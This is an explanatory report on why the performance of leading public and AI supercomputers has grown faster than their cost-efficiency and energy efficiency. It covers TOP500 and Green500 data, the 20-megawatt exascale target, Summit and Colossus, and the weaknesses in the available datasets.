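# The gap between growth in supercomputer performance and growth in cost-efficiency and energy efficiency

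## Measures of computing power, cost and energy, and how they are linked

A supercomputer is a machine in which thousands of processors work on one problem together. Until the early 2020s, governments owned most of the largest ones and used them for scientific research. Companies have since built larger ones to train artificial intelligence (AI) models and run them for customers. The performance of the top machines has grown quickly. The amount of computing available per dollar and per unit of electricity has also grown, but more slowly, so the largest machines now cost more and use more electricity than earlier ones did.

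When supercomputer performance grows faster than cost-efficiency and energy efficiency, budgets and electricity use must grow too. The size of the gap is harder to determine because published figures for "performance", "cost" and "efficiency" often measure different things under the same name.

### Operations per second

The basic unit of computing is the floating-point operation (FLOP), such as one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. A FLOP is an amount of work, while FLOP/s (operations per second) is a speed. A teraFLOP/s is 10^12 operations per second, a petaFLOP/s is 10^15 and an exaFLOP/s is 10^18.

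A chip's speed depends on how many bits (zeros and ones) it uses to store each number. More bits make a number more precise but require more storage and processing, according to *Machine learning hardware*, a database from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compares the choice to writing a sum of money down to the cent or rounding it to "$15 billion". Many scientific simulations need 64 bits because rounding errors accumulate over millions of steps, but AI training can use much less precise numbers. Developers mostly used 32 bits for training until the 2010s, moved to 16 late in that decade and have since begun to move to 8. Some finished models run on 4.

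Analysts often measure other AI hardware against NVIDIA's H100 chip, whose data sheet shows the effect. The table compares NVIDIA's ratings for the H100 with those for Rubin, its current chip.

| Number format | H100, peak teraFLOP/s | Rubin, peak teraFLOP/s | Rubin ÷ H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 34 | 33 | 1.0 |
| 32-bit | 67 | 130 | 1.9 |
| 16-bit | 989 | 4,000 | 4.0 |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 17,500 | 8.8 |
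| 4-bit | not listed | 35,000 | |

The same H100 is 58 times as fast at 8 bits as at 64. Most of the jump comes between 32 and 16 bits, where the ratings switch to the chip's tensor cores, circuits that only multiply grids of numbers, the bulk of the work in AI. The H100's data sheet lists 1,979 for 16 bits and 3,958 for 8. Those are "sparse" ratings, which apply when half the numbers in one of the grids are zeros and the chip can skip them. The table lists half these values, the "dense" ratings, which don't depend on skipping zeros.

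The last column matters more for measuring growth. By these ratings, a physicist who needs 64-bit numbers gained nothing from the newer chip, while an AI developer who can use 8-bit numbers gained almost nine-fold. A growth rate is therefore almost meaningless unless the number format is stated. Epoch AI found that, on average across many chips, 16-bit tensor operations run about 11 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit ones, and that such formats account for about half of the improvement in chip performance since they appeared. This source of growth will run short, because few bits can be removed from a 4-bit number. Pilz and colleagues hold the format fixed at 16 bits, which 92% of the machines in their analysis support, and accept that this misses what companies gained by using fewer bits.

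The "H100-equivalent", a popular unit that expresses a machine's capacity as a number of H100s, has the same problem. One Rubin has the computing power of four H100s at 16 bits and nearly nine at 8 bits. Pilz and colleagues use a 16-bit version of the unit in one table and the highest rating among several formats elsewhere.

All these ratings are peak performance, the speed a chip could reach if it never waited for data. Sustained performance is the speed a machine achieves on real work or on a benchmark. LineShine, a Chinese machine, took first place in June 2026 on the list that TOP500 (2026) has published since 1993, and it still ranked first in November. Its theoretical peak is 2.736 exaFLOP/s. It sustained 2.198 exaFLOP/s, or 80% of peak, on Linpack, the benchmark used for the ranking, which solves an enormous set of linear equations with 64-bit numbers. On HPCG, a benchmark closer to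 the data-heavy pattern of real scientific programs, it sustained 0.022 exaFLOP/s, less than 1% of peak. El Capitan, the American machine in second place, reached 1.809 exaFLOP/s on Linpack and 16.7 exaFLOP/s on a version that does much of the work in lower precision.

For AI training, Pilz and colleagues assume that a machine sustains 40% of its peak performance. As long as that share stays roughly constant, peak and sustained performance grow at the same rate, so peak figures are adequate for measuring trends even where they overstate the level of performance. They are less useful for running trained models, where memory and the links between chips often limit speed. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for running AI agents, models that work through long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold.

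### What a dollar buys

Cost-efficiency, or price-performance, is computing divided by money. The money can be the price of the hardware or the price of an hour's use.

When cost means the price of hardware, cost-efficiency is measured in FLOP/s per dollar, but that price can be defined in more than one way. Epoch AI records each chip's price at release, without adjusting for inflation or bulk discounts. For its *Trends in AI* dashboard, it instead calculates the average performance bought per dollar across all spending on AI chips in a quarter, in constant dollars. That average can change when buyers switch from an old chip to a new one, even if neither chip's price changes.

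Where an owner has not published the cost of a supercomputer, Pilz and colleagues estimate it from the price of its chips. They multiply that price by 1.64 to include the rest of the server and by 1.23 to include the network between servers, then take off 15% for the discount that large buyers negotiate. The result is about 1.7 times the price of the chips alone, and it leaves out the building, electricity and upkeep. They expect the estimate to be within a factor of three of the true cost in nine cases out of ten. That is a wide margin for a single machine, but it affects a trend across dozens of machines less.

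Cloud customers pay for computing by the hour, and the measure for them is FLOP per dollar, where FLOP is an amount of work rather than a speed. Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, was the largest AI supercomputer known to Pilz and colleagues in March 2025. They estimate that its hardware cost $7 billion for 200,000 chips, or $35,000 a chip. If the owner writes that off over four years of constant use (an assumption for illustration), each chip costs one dollar an hour. An H100 running at 40% of its 16-bit peak performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations in that hour. The customer's price also has to cover electricity, staff, the building and the owner's profit.

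The hourly cost of computing can change even when the price of the hardware does not. Keeping chips for six years instead of four lowers the owner's cost per hour for the same purchase price, and a shortage can raise hourly rents while the list price stays the same.

### What a watt buys

Energy efficiency is performance divided by power, measured in FLOP/s per watt. One watt is one joule per second, so FLOP/s per watt is the same as FLOP per joule. LineShine draws 42.2 megawatts (MW) when running Linpack and performs about 52 billion 64-bit operations per joule.

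The answer depends on where the meter sits. Colossus again makes a convenient case, because the method of Pilz and colleagues takes it apart:

- An H100 draws up to 700 watts, which gives 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule.
- Ordinary processors, network switches and storage roughly double the load, to about 1,420 watts for each AI chip. This is the IT power, the power that reaches the computing equipment. Efficiency is now 0.7 trillion operations per joule.
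- Cooling and losses in power conversion add another 10%, for a facility power of about 1,560 watts per chip and an efficiency of 0.63 trillion.

A site with 200,000 chips needs about 313 MW. The chip alone appears more than twice as efficient as the whole facility, and both efficiency figures are correct.

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of facility power to IT power. *PUE*, by The Green Grid, the industry consortium that promoted the measure, gives the example of a site with a PUE of 2.0, where only half the energy reaches the IT equipment. A value of 1.0 would mean no overhead, as IEEE's *Power Usage Effectiveness* notes. Operators calculate PUE from a full year's energy use because cooling needs change with the season, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Energy Efficiency*. Pilz and colleagues assume that AI data centres improved from 1.22 in 2019 to 1.10 in 2025. At 1.10,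 eliminating all overhead would save 9% of the site's power, and any further gains would have to come from the computing equipment. PUE does not measure the efficiency of that equipment, so a data centre full of obsolete chips can still have a PUE close to 1.0.

The number format affects energy efficiency as much as it affects speed. NVIDIA's specification for a 100 MW site with 40,000 Rubin chips implies 1.6 trillion operations per joule at 16 bits and 14 trillion at 4 bits, with the site drawing the same power in both cases.

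Energy-efficiency figures also depend on whether performance is divided by peak or average power. Pilz and colleagues divide peak performance by the most power the site could need. The TOP500 list gives sustained Linpack performance and the average power during the test. For machines where Pilz and colleagues had both power figures, peak power was about 1.5 times the average. Efficiency levels from the two sources are therefore not comparable, though trends may be.

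Power capacity is the greatest load a site can supply or draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW), and it determines what grid connection or power plant the owner needs. The electricity bill depends instead on energy use, which is power multiplied by time. A 300 MW site running at full load all year would use 2.6 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 2.6 billion kilowatt-hours. At two-thirds of that load on average, it would use about 1.75 TWh but still need the 300 MW connection.

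### Training and running

Developers use these machines for two jobs with quite different costs. The first, training, produces a model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output, over many examples. Training happens once per model and is measured by the total number of operations, in FLOP. A machine with the 16-bit peak performance of Colossus, running at 40% of that peak for 100 days, would perform about 7 × 10^26 operations.

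Running a trained model, called inference, costs far less per use than training it, but the cost recurs with every use. A popular model can therefore use more computing over its lifetime in inference than it did in training. Claims about an AI system's cost often do not specify whether the figure covers training or inference.

Training compute also grows faster than supercomputer performance because developers have run training for longer, which increases the compute used without requiring a bigger machine. Pilz and colleagues cite growth in the length of the largest runs by a factor of 1.4 per year.

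### Two identities and a worked example

A machine's performance equals the money spent on it multiplied by the performance each dollar bought. It also equals the machine's power multiplied by its performance per watt. Compare the largest machine of one year with the largest of the next, and the same holds for the growth factors:

growth in performance = growth in spending × growth in cost-efficiency

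growth in performance = growth in power × growth in energy efficiency

Both equations are true by definition, provided that every term refers to the same machines, the same number format and the same boundary for costs or power. Published trends fit them only roughly, because researchers estimate each trend separately from patchy data. Pilz and colleagues found that power grew by a factor of 2.0 a year and energy efficiency by 1.34. Multiplying these gives 2.7, compared with the 2.5 they measured for performance. On Epoch AI's dashboard, training compute grows by a factor of 5 a year and training cost by 3.5, which implies that cost-efficiency grows by 1.43. Epoch AI's separate estimate of cost-efficiency growth for chips, over a shorter period, is 1.49.

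Dividing the growth factor for performance by the growth factor for cost-efficiency gives the gap between them, which equals the growth in spending. The same calculation with energy efficiency gives the growth in power.

Sources state growth either as a yearly factor, g, or as a doubling time. After t years a quantity has grown by g^t, and setting this equal to 2 gives

doubling time in years = ln 2 / ln g

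where ln is the natural logarithm. A factor of 2.5 a year is a doubling every 0.76 years, or nine months. A factor of 1.25 means a doubling every 3.1 years.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the largest machine draws 10 MW, and that each year its performance grows by a factor of 2.5 and its energy efficiency by a factor of 1.25. Its power draw must then grow by a factor of 2.5 / 1.25 = 2 each year, reaching 20 MW after one year.

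| Year | Performance (year 0 = 1) | Operations per joule (year 0 = 1) | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 MW |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 20 MW |
| 2 | 6.3 | 1.56 | 40 MW |
| 3 | 15.6 | 1.95 | 80 MW |
| 4 | 39 | 2.44 | 160 MW |
| 5 | 98 | 3.05 | 320 MW |

After five years the largest machine is 98 times as fast and draws 32 times the power, so each operation takes about a third of the energy it took at the start. A machine with the original performance would now need only 3.3 MW. Total power rose 32-fold because the owners chose to buy much more computing. The same arithmetic applies to cost. If budgets rose 32-fold for the same 98-fold gain in performance, each unit of performance would cost about a third as much as before.

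Suppose the owners in the example can get no more than 320 MW of power. Once they reach that limit, performance can grow only as fast as efficiency, which still improves by a factor of 1.25 a year. Performance then takes more than three years to double, instead of nine months.

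## Public supercomputers: performance against performance per watt

Public supercomputers, which governments and universities run mostly for research, offer the longest record for testing these equations. Their owners have published performance since 1993 and, in many cases, power draw since 2008. Over most of that time, the performance of the fastest machine grew faster than its energy efficiency, and its owners made up the difference by using more electricity. For a few years in the 2010s the gap nearly closed, and power use hardly had to rise.

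### What the two lists measure

To enter the TOP500 list, an owner runs Linpack, a 64-bit equation-solving benchmark, and submits the result. The Green500 list ranks the same machines by that result divided by the power they drew during the run, measured in gigaFLOP/s per watt, or billions of operations per joule.

Efficiency tends to fall slightly as a system grows, which gives small machines an advantage on the Green500 (TOP500, 2026). KAIROS, at the University of Toulouse, ranks first with 73.28 gigaFLOP/s per watt and draws only 46 kilowatts. Germany's JUPITER uses the same NVIDIA chips and the same cabinet design, but it draws 343 times as much power and achieves 63.3 gigaFLOP/s per watt. The Green500 record is therefore about 16% higher than the efficiency of a machine near the top of the main list that uses the same technology.

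Both lists are also incomplete. Owners enter voluntarily and measure their own machines, with almost no independent checks, according to Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues (2024) in *Green HPC*. China's national laboratories and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois did not submit results for the November 2025 list, The Next Platform (2025) reported, though a Chinese centre has since entered LineShine. Benhari and colleagues describe the TOP500 as fairly complete in its early years but much less so in the past decade, because most of the big cloud companies see no reason to take part. The current top ten includes one machine from Microsoft, with no power figure, and two from the Italian energy company Eni. The lists are therefore a good guide to publicly funded scientific computing, but not to the clusters that companies build for AI.

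### How far performance has outgrown efficiency

Benhari and colleagues analysed the lists up to 2023 and estimated that Linpack performance doubled every 1.87 years, or grew by a factor of 1.45 a year. The Green500 record rose from 4.5 gigaFLOP/s per watt in late 2013 to 65.39 in 2023, or by a factor of 1.31 a year. On these figures, the ratio of performance to efficiency grew by about 11% a year.

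The factor of 1.45 is too low for the fastest machine, though. According to *Technical Challenges of Exascale Computing*, by JASON (2013), a group of scientists who advise the US government, an American machine reached one teraFLOP/s in 1997. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, held first place in 2023 with 1.194 exaFLOP/s. That is a 1.2-million-fold increase in 26 years, whereas doubling every 1.87 years would have produced only a 15,000-fold increase. In the data that Benhari and colleagues tabulate for 2010 to 2022, the performance of the machine in first place also grew faster, by a factor of 1.66 a year, compared with 1.48 for all 500 machines. Their headline rate seems to describe the list as a whole better than it describes the fastest machine.

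The two rates are also hard to compare because the efficiency record usually belongs to a small machine, not to the fastest one. Semiconductor Engineering avoids this problem by following the machine ranked fastest at each point from 2008 to 2023. Performance grew by a factor of 1.56 a year and performance per watt by 1.38, which implies that power use grew by about 1.13.

Roadrunner, the first machine in that series and the first to sustain a petaFLOP/s, drew 2.345 MW in 2008. Frontier, the last in the series, drew 22.7 MW in 2023. It was more than a thousand times as fast but about 120 times as energy-efficient, so it needed nearly ten times the power. If both trends continued, a machine of 1,000 exaFLOP/s would arrive around 2038 and draw roughly 200 MW.

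### Why the gap closed in the 2010s

The best evidence against a permanent gap comes from a 2019 study that Jonathan Koomey wrote with Zachary Schmidt and Samuel Naffziger, and which he summarises in *Our analysis of supercomputer efficiency over time*. The performance of the most powerful machines doubled about every year between 2002 and 2009, but only every 2.3 years between 2009 and 2019. Their efficiency doubled every 2.1 years in the later period. Performance therefore grew by a factor of 1.35 a year and efficiency by 1.39, so the gap slightly reversed. At these rates, the power draw of a leading machine should have fallen by about a quarter over the decade.

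The efficiency result looks sturdy. Koomey and his co-authors found the same 2.1 years for the top machine, for the top tenth of the list and for all the machines on it, although the fit loosened as they added more machines. (The chip maker AMD, where Naffziger works, commissioned the study and used it to show off Frontier, which contains AMD chips. That is a reason for care with the comparison to Frontier, less so with the historical trend.)

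The performance result depends more on method. The study counts each machine once, in the year it started work. If no new machine took first place that year, the top data point is presumably the fastest new machine, which may be slower than the previous year's leader. Benhari and colleagues instead compare the machines ranked first at four-year intervals, and on that basis performance rose 56-fold from November 2010 to November 2018. Koomey's trend line gives about an 11-fold rise over eight years. Much of the slowdown he reports may therefore come from years in which nobody installed a record-breaking machine.

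Power data support a narrower version of his finding. Benhari and colleagues found that the average electricity use of the leading machines barely changed from 2014 to 2018, while the performance of the top five rose 4.7-fold. Nearly all of that gain must have come from efficiency. Over the next four years, performance rose 5.3-fold and electricity use roughly doubled, so performance was again growing faster than efficiency. Chiroma (2025), in *Investigating Supercomputer Performance with Sustainability in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, also found that performance and power rose rapidly together over five years.

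Physical limits partly explain the quiet years. Until about 2004, engineers could halve the dimensions of a transistor, halve its voltage and double its clock speed. JASON calculates that a chip could then do eight times as much for the same total power. After that, leaking current stopped voltages from falling further, and heat stopped clock speeds from rising. Designers could still add processor cores, but a faster machine now needed far more of them working in parallel.

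Efficiency kept improving partly because centres bought accelerators, chips that do a narrower range of calculations than an ordinary processor but use less energy per calculation. In the Green500 data that Benhari and colleagues examined, the best machines with accelerators were about ten times as efficient as the best without.

Budgets also limited performance. JASON put the typical budget for a top machine at the US Department of Energy at $100–200 million in 2013. When a centre's budget and electricity supply are fixed, its performance can't grow faster than its efficiency, so there is no gap to measure. Timothy Prickett Morgan, interviewing Koomey and Naffziger for The Next Platform (*The Supercomputing Efficiency Curve Bends In The Right Direction*), extrapolated that a 10-exaFLOP/s machine would cost $1.8 billion and draw 100 to 120 MW. He said no government agency would spend that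 much.

None of these studies tests how much budgets contributed to the slowdown. But flat budgets would produce the pattern in the power data, and the pattern ended when governments began to install machines that drew 20 MW or more. If budgets explain the pattern, the gap closed in the 2010s at least as much because of what public agencies were willing to spend as because of the technology. That decade would then be a weak guide to what happens when buyers have more money.

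### The 20-megawatt exascale target

Governments had anticipated the power problem. The computer scientist Peter Kogge writes in IEEE Spectrum (2011) that the US defence research agency DARPA asked him in 2007 to work out what it would take to build an exascale machine, one that performs at least an exaFLOP/s, by 2015. The study used 20 MW as its benchmark for power, and the Department of Energy later adopted roughly the same figure as its power budget. According to JASON, that was a typical load for a large data centre at the time.

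An exascale machine performs 10^18 operations per second, so each picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) used per operation adds one megawatt to its power draw. The 20 MW target therefore allows 20 picojoules per operation, or 50 gigaFLOP/s per watt. Roadrunner, the fastest supercomputer of 2008, used about 2,300 picojoules per operation. An exascale machine with the same efficiency would have drawn about 2.3 GW, and engineers would have had to double efficiency every year to reach 20 MW by 2015.

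Kogge's panel reported in September 2008 that current trends were "insufficient" to reach exascale in the next five to ten years. Scientific Computing's *Power a Major Hurdle on Road to Exascale* reported that the news shocked the field. Early estimates of the power an exascale machine would need were far above the target. A presentation from NERSC, a US government computing centre, lists 130 MW from a Department of Energy report and a provisional 60 MW from the DARPA study, including 20 MW for memory.

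Moving data was the main difficulty, because fetching a number from memory can take much more energy than doing arithmetic on it. JASON calculated that a machine that fetched one number per operation would draw 1.3 GW with 2013 hardware and 320 MW with 2020 hardware. It still expected someone to build a machine with a peak of one exaFLOP/s in 20 MW within six to ten years. But such a machine would have too little memory, and too slow a connection to it, for many of the programs the government wanted to run.

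Frontier passed one exaFLOP/s on Linpack in 2022, seven years after DARPA's date and within JASON's range. Four more machines have since passed it. The figures below come from the June 2026 TOP500 list and are the same in the November list.

| Machine | Linpack, exaFLOP/s | Power, MW | GigaFLOP/s per watt | MW per exaFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine (China) | 2.198 | 42.2 | 52.1 | 19.2 |
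| El Capitan (US) | 1.809 | 29.7 | 60.9 | 16.4 |
| Frontier (US) | 1.353 | 24.6 | 55.0 | 18.2 |
| Aurora (US) | 1.012 | 38.7 | 26.2 | 38.2 |
| JUPITER (Germany) | 1.000 | 15.8 | 63.3 | 15.8 |

Four of the five machines need less than 20 MW for each exaFLOP/s, so engineers met the efficiency target. Only JUPITER draws less than 20 MW in total. The owners of the other three efficient machines used the improvement to build larger systems than the exascale machine DARPA had asked about.

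Aurora is the exception, as it is barely faster than JUPITER but draws almost two and a half times the power. One reason is that it sustains only 51% of its theoretical peak on Linpack, compared with 82% for JUPITER. Differences in design can evidently outweigh several years of average progress, so a trend fitted to a handful of leading machines is sensitive to each one.

JASON's warning about memory has also held up. LineShine and El Capitan each sustain about 1% of their Linpack speed on HPCG, a data-heavy benchmark on which El Capitan reaches 17.4 petaFLOP/s. If the two machines draw roughly as much power on HPCG as on Linpack, both perform between 0.5 and 0.6 gigaFLOP/s per watt, which is about as efficient as Roadrunner was on Linpack in 2008.

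### The list in November 2026

LineShine, the newest top-ranked supercomputer, at the national supercomputing centre in Shenzhen, is 21.5% faster than El Capitan but draws 42% more power and is 15% less energy-efficient. It is even slightly less efficient than Frontier was in 2023.

LineShine is unusual, however, because it has no accelerators and runs entirely on processors designed in China. According to experts cited by The Express Tribune (2026), its first place may have more to do with Beijing's wish to show self-sufficiency than with its standing in AI. A fairer comparison is with Japan's Fugaku, which dates from 2020 and also has no accelerators. Fugaku performs 14.8 gigaFLOP/s per watt, so LineShine is 3.5 times as efficient, which is an improvement by a factor of about 1.23 a year. Morgan had guessed in his interview that an exascale machine without accelerators would draw around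 80 MW. LineShine draws about half that much power and is more than twice as fast as such a machine.

The ten fastest machines and the ten most efficient ones are the same as in June, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown as AI data centers* (2026). Only 27 of the 500 machines are new, down from 45 a year earlier and the fewest since the list began. The fastest newcomer, South Korea's HANGANG, entered in twelfth place. The combined performance of all 500 rose by 4.4% in six months, or about 9% a year, compared with about 36% a year between 2018 and 2022.

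According to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026), the organisers blame a shortage of hardware rather than a slowdown in technology. They say the largest cloud companies are buying so much hardware for AI that memory and other components have become hard for anyone else to get. They cite an estimate that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. On this account, computing is still growing quickly, but in places the list doesn't cover.

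A shortage could well explain why so few centres installed new machines. It explains less well why the Green500 record for energy efficiency has risen by less than 1% in two years. The record was 72.73 gigaFLOP/s per watt in November 2024, when a small test machine for JUPITER ranked first (TOP500, 2024). KAIROS raised it to 73.28 a year later and still holds it. Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues (2025) had already written in *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* that the best efficiency was stagnating.

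The chips are a more likely cause. KAIROS and the two machines ranked behind it all use NVIDIA's GH200, which is from the same generation as the H100. NVIDIA has since focused on the shorter number formats that AI uses, and its Rubin chip has a slightly lower 64-bit rating than the H100. For this reason, The Register's *Nvidia's green500 dominance continues as France's Kairos super takes efficiency title* (2025) questions whether NVIDIA can keep its lead on the Green500.

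## AI supercomputers: how fast performance, cost and power have grown

The performance of AI clusters left out of the TOP500 list has grown much faster than that of the public machines on it. Between 2019 and 2025, the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew about 2.5-fold a year, but their energy efficiency improved no faster than that of public supercomputers. Their owners, increasingly companies rather than governments, achieved the faster growth by roughly doubling both hardware spending and power every year.

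### Growth from 2019 to 2025

These rates come from Pilz and colleagues, who compiled a dataset because no comprehensive public one existed. They searched the web in 12-day windows, used a language model to extract cluster names and chip counts from the results, and checked the candidates by hand. A cluster qualified if it had chips suited to training AI models and at least 1% of the performance of the fastest AI supercomputer of its time. They found about 500 clusters from 2019 to early 2025 and kept 389 after removing duplicates, doubtful reports and unfinished sites.

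The growth rates rest on only 57 of these, the ones that ranked among the ten fastest in the world when they began operating.

| Quantity | Yearly factor | 90% interval | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 2.5 | 2.4–2.7 | 9 months |
| Number of chips | 1.6 | 1.5–1.8 | 18 months |
| Performance per chip | 1.6 | 1.5–1.7 | 18 months |
| Hardware cost, in 2025 dollars | 1.9 | 1.8–2.1 | 13 months |
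| Power | 2.0 | 1.6–2.2 | 12 months |
| Energy efficiency | 1.34 | 1.25–1.43 | 28 months |
| Cost-efficiency (derived) | 1.3 | about 1.2–1.45 | 30 months |

Performance means peak 16-bit performance, and power means the most the whole facility could draw. The last row, which is not in the paper, is the growth in performance divided by the growth in cost (2.5 / 1.9). Its interval assumes that the errors in those two trends are independent.

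At these rates, performance increased 240-fold over six years. Cost-efficiency and energy efficiency each improved only five- or sixfold, so spending and power use each had to grow by a factor of roughly 40 to 65, depending on which rates one uses.

About half of the yearly growth in performance came from using more chips and half from using faster ones. The 16-bit performance of AI chips in general grew by a factor of 1.38 a year. Chips in these supercomputers improved faster, probably because the owners of top machines buy the newest models. NVIDIA's V100 supplied over 90% of installed performance between 2019 and 2021. Its successor, the A100, was the most common chip by 2023, and the H100 supplied more than half of installed performance by July 2024.

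The newer chips also cost more and draw more power. Power per chip, including its share of servers and cooling, grew by a factor of 1.25 a year, calculated by dividing the growth in total power by the growth in the number of chips. Cost per chip, calculated the same way, grew by a factor of 1.19 a year. An owner who kept the number of chips constant and always used the latest model would have needed about a quarter more power each year.

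A comparison with public supercomputers shows how much of the gap depends on budgets. The energy efficiency of the top-ranked public machines from 2008 to 2023 improved by a factor of 1.38 a year, compared with 1.34 for the AI machines. These figures use different number formats and measures of power, so the small difference means little. But the public machines' power grew by a factor of only 1.13 a year, compared with 2.0 for the AI machines.

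Within the dataset, the performance of leading company-owned machines grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, compared with 1.9 for those owned by governments and universities. The most expensive government machines, Frontier and El Capitan, cost about $600 million each, less than a tenth of the estimated cost of xAI's Colossus. Companies' share of the dataset's total performance rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.

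The companies used much of this capacity to train larger models. Epoch AI calculates that Colossus could repeat the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in under two hours instead of two weeks. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing used in the largest training runs grew by a factor of 4.2 a year between 2018 and 2024. Their own data fit that estimate well. The performance of company machines, each measured in its fastest format of 8, 16 or 32 bits, grew by a factor of 3.0 a year and training runs lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year, which multiply to 4.2. Measured in 16-bit format alone, performance grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, so the 8-bit format seems to have added about 10% a year.

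### Weaknesses in the data

The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, and its coverage varies by company. Pilz and colleagues estimate that it includes 43% of the capacity at Meta, 20% at Microsoft, 10% at Amazon's cloud business and none at Apple. They found less than 4% of TPUs, the AI chips that Google makes for its own use.

A trend in the top ten would be distorted by missing large machines, though not small ones. In the paper, the fastest machine in June 2024 was a Meta cluster of 24,576 H100s. A later dataset from Epoch AI lists a Google site at Papillion with the equivalent of 80,000 H100s by August 2024. The site may not have worked as a single cluster, and it may have been smaller in June, but it suggests that the paper's ranking left out some of the biggest machines, especially Google's.

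The growth estimate also depends on the starting date. Pilz and colleagues left out 2017 and 2018 because they had too little data for those years. This probably makes growth look steeper, because several machines they found from that period were well above the later trend. The peak performance of the top-ranked machine also grew much less smoothly than the fitted trend. It rose only seven-fold in the five years to June 2024, or 1.5-fold a year, and then eight-fold in the nine months to March 2025, when Colossus led. The factor of 2.5 therefore describes the machines entering the top ten better than it describes the record performance.

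The costs of public and private supercomputers are hard to compare, mainly because public laboratories sometimes publish what they paid, while company costs are mostly estimated from chip prices. Pilz and colleagues also cite reporting that companies have historically paid 1.5 to 2 times as much as public laboratories for the same chips. By their paper's figures, El Capitan has 22% of Colossus's performance for less than 9% of its cost, or about 2.6 times as much computing per dollar.

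As companies replaced laboratories in the top ten, the cost data shifted from discounted prices to estimates that assume a standard 15% discount. This shift would exaggerate the growth in cost, so cost-efficiency may have improved somewhat faster than the implied factor of 1.3.

The power figures raise a different difficulty. Owners reported the power of only 15% of the machines. For the rest, Pilz and colleagues used this formula:

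power = rated power of one chip × number of chips × 2.03 × PUE

The factor of 2.03 covers the rest of the computing equipment, and PUE covers cooling and conversion losses. Performance and power are both proportional to the number of chips, so dividing one by the other cancels that number. The result is the efficiency on the chip's data sheet, divided by a constant and by a PUE that falls slowly according to an industry-wide trend.

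For most of the machines, then, the efficiency trend is based on data sheets. Pilz and colleagues conclude that nearly all the improvement came from better chips, but their formula could show little else. They acknowledge that it assumes the rest of the server does not become more efficient relative to the chips.

They test the formula on machines that have both a reported and an estimated figure, and the two have a correlation of 0.97. This is only limited reassurance, because the machines differ so much in size that the figures would correlate strongly even if every estimate were 30% too high. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* provides a better check. It puts the chips' share of power in leading AI data centres at about 40%, compared with the 45% that the formula implies for 2025. The overhead therefore looks about right for recent machines, but this comparison can't confirm it for those built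 in 2019.

These figures are all based on peak performance. If chips in clusters of 200,000 spend more of their time waiting for one another than chips in clusters of 20,000, useful performance has grown by less than a factor of 2.5 a year, and useful work per dollar and per joule has also grown more slowly than the peak figures.

### From Summit to Colossus

Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, was the fastest AI supercomputer in January 2019, and Colossus was the fastest in March 2025.

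Summit has 27,648 V100 chips, each with a 16-bit peak of 125 teraFLOP/s, for a total of 3.46 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Colossus had 200,000 chips, mostly H100s and some H200s, each with a 16-bit peak of 989 teraFLOP/s, for a total of 1.98 × 10^20 FLOP/s. A footnote in the paper gives Summit's total as 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which must be a misprint, because it would make Colossus only six times as fast and the same passage gives a ratio of over 50.

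| | Summit | Colossus | Ratio | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 27,648 | 200,000 | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| 16-bit peak, FLOP/s | 3.46 × 10^18 | 1.98 × 10^20 | 57 | 1.9 |
| Power | 13 MW | 300 MW | 23 | 1.7 |
| Hardware cost, in 2025 dollars | $200 million | $7 billion | 35 | 1.8 |
| GigaFLOP/s per watt | 270 | 660 | 2.5 | 1.16 |
| GigaFLOP/s per dollar | 17 | 28 | 1.6 | 1.08 |

Efficiency rose much less than the fitted trends imply. Energy efficiency would have increased six-fold over the same six years if it had grown by a factor of 1.34 a year, but it increased 2.5-fold. Cost-efficiency would have increased more than five-fold at its implied growth rate, but it increased 1.6-fold.

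One reason is that Summit was unusually good for its time, which makes it a high starting point for comparison. It began operating before 2019, so it is not among the 57 machines the trend is based on. Some later entrants to the top ten had weaker chips. Sunway OceanLight, the Chinese machine that led in 2021, used about 108,000 processors to reach less than twice Summit's performance, so each processor was less than half as fast as one of Summit's V100s.

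The power figures also seem to come from different methods. Summit's 13 MW is only 470 watts per chip, including the power used by the rest of the machine. NVIDIA rates the chip, a V100, at 300 watts, so the formula in the paper would have given about 740 watts per chip and 20 MW for the whole machine. Pilz and colleagues estimated the 300 MW for Colossus. Applying the formula to both machines gives a 3.9-fold gain in energy efficiency, or about 1.25-fold a year, which is at the bottom of the 90% interval for the trend.

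Cost has a similar problem. Pilz and colleagues cite a report implying that Oak Ridge got Summit's AI chips at nearly half price. If the whole machine had cost twice as much, computing per dollar would have grown 3.3-fold, or by a factor of 1.2 a year. The price of Colossus is even less certain. If it is off by up to a factor of three in either direction, the change in cost-efficiency could be anything from a halving to a five-fold improvement.

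This pair of machines is therefore poor evidence of how quickly efficiency improved, and the fitted trends deserve more weight. The pair is better evidence that performance grew partly through greater power use and spending, since even after these corrections Colossus needs about 15 times Summit's power and cost about 17 times as much.

### The largest sites since 2024

In the newer dataset from Epoch AI, Colossus held the record for nearly ten months, until Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, overtook it in June 2025. The dataset covers whole data centres, which Epoch AI defines as groups of buildings, usually less than 10 km apart, that may or may not share a network. A site can therefore be larger than any single AI supercomputer on it, so the newer record isn't a direct continuation of the older one. The newer dataset also measures IT power, which excludes cooling, and 8-bit rather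 than 16-bit performance.

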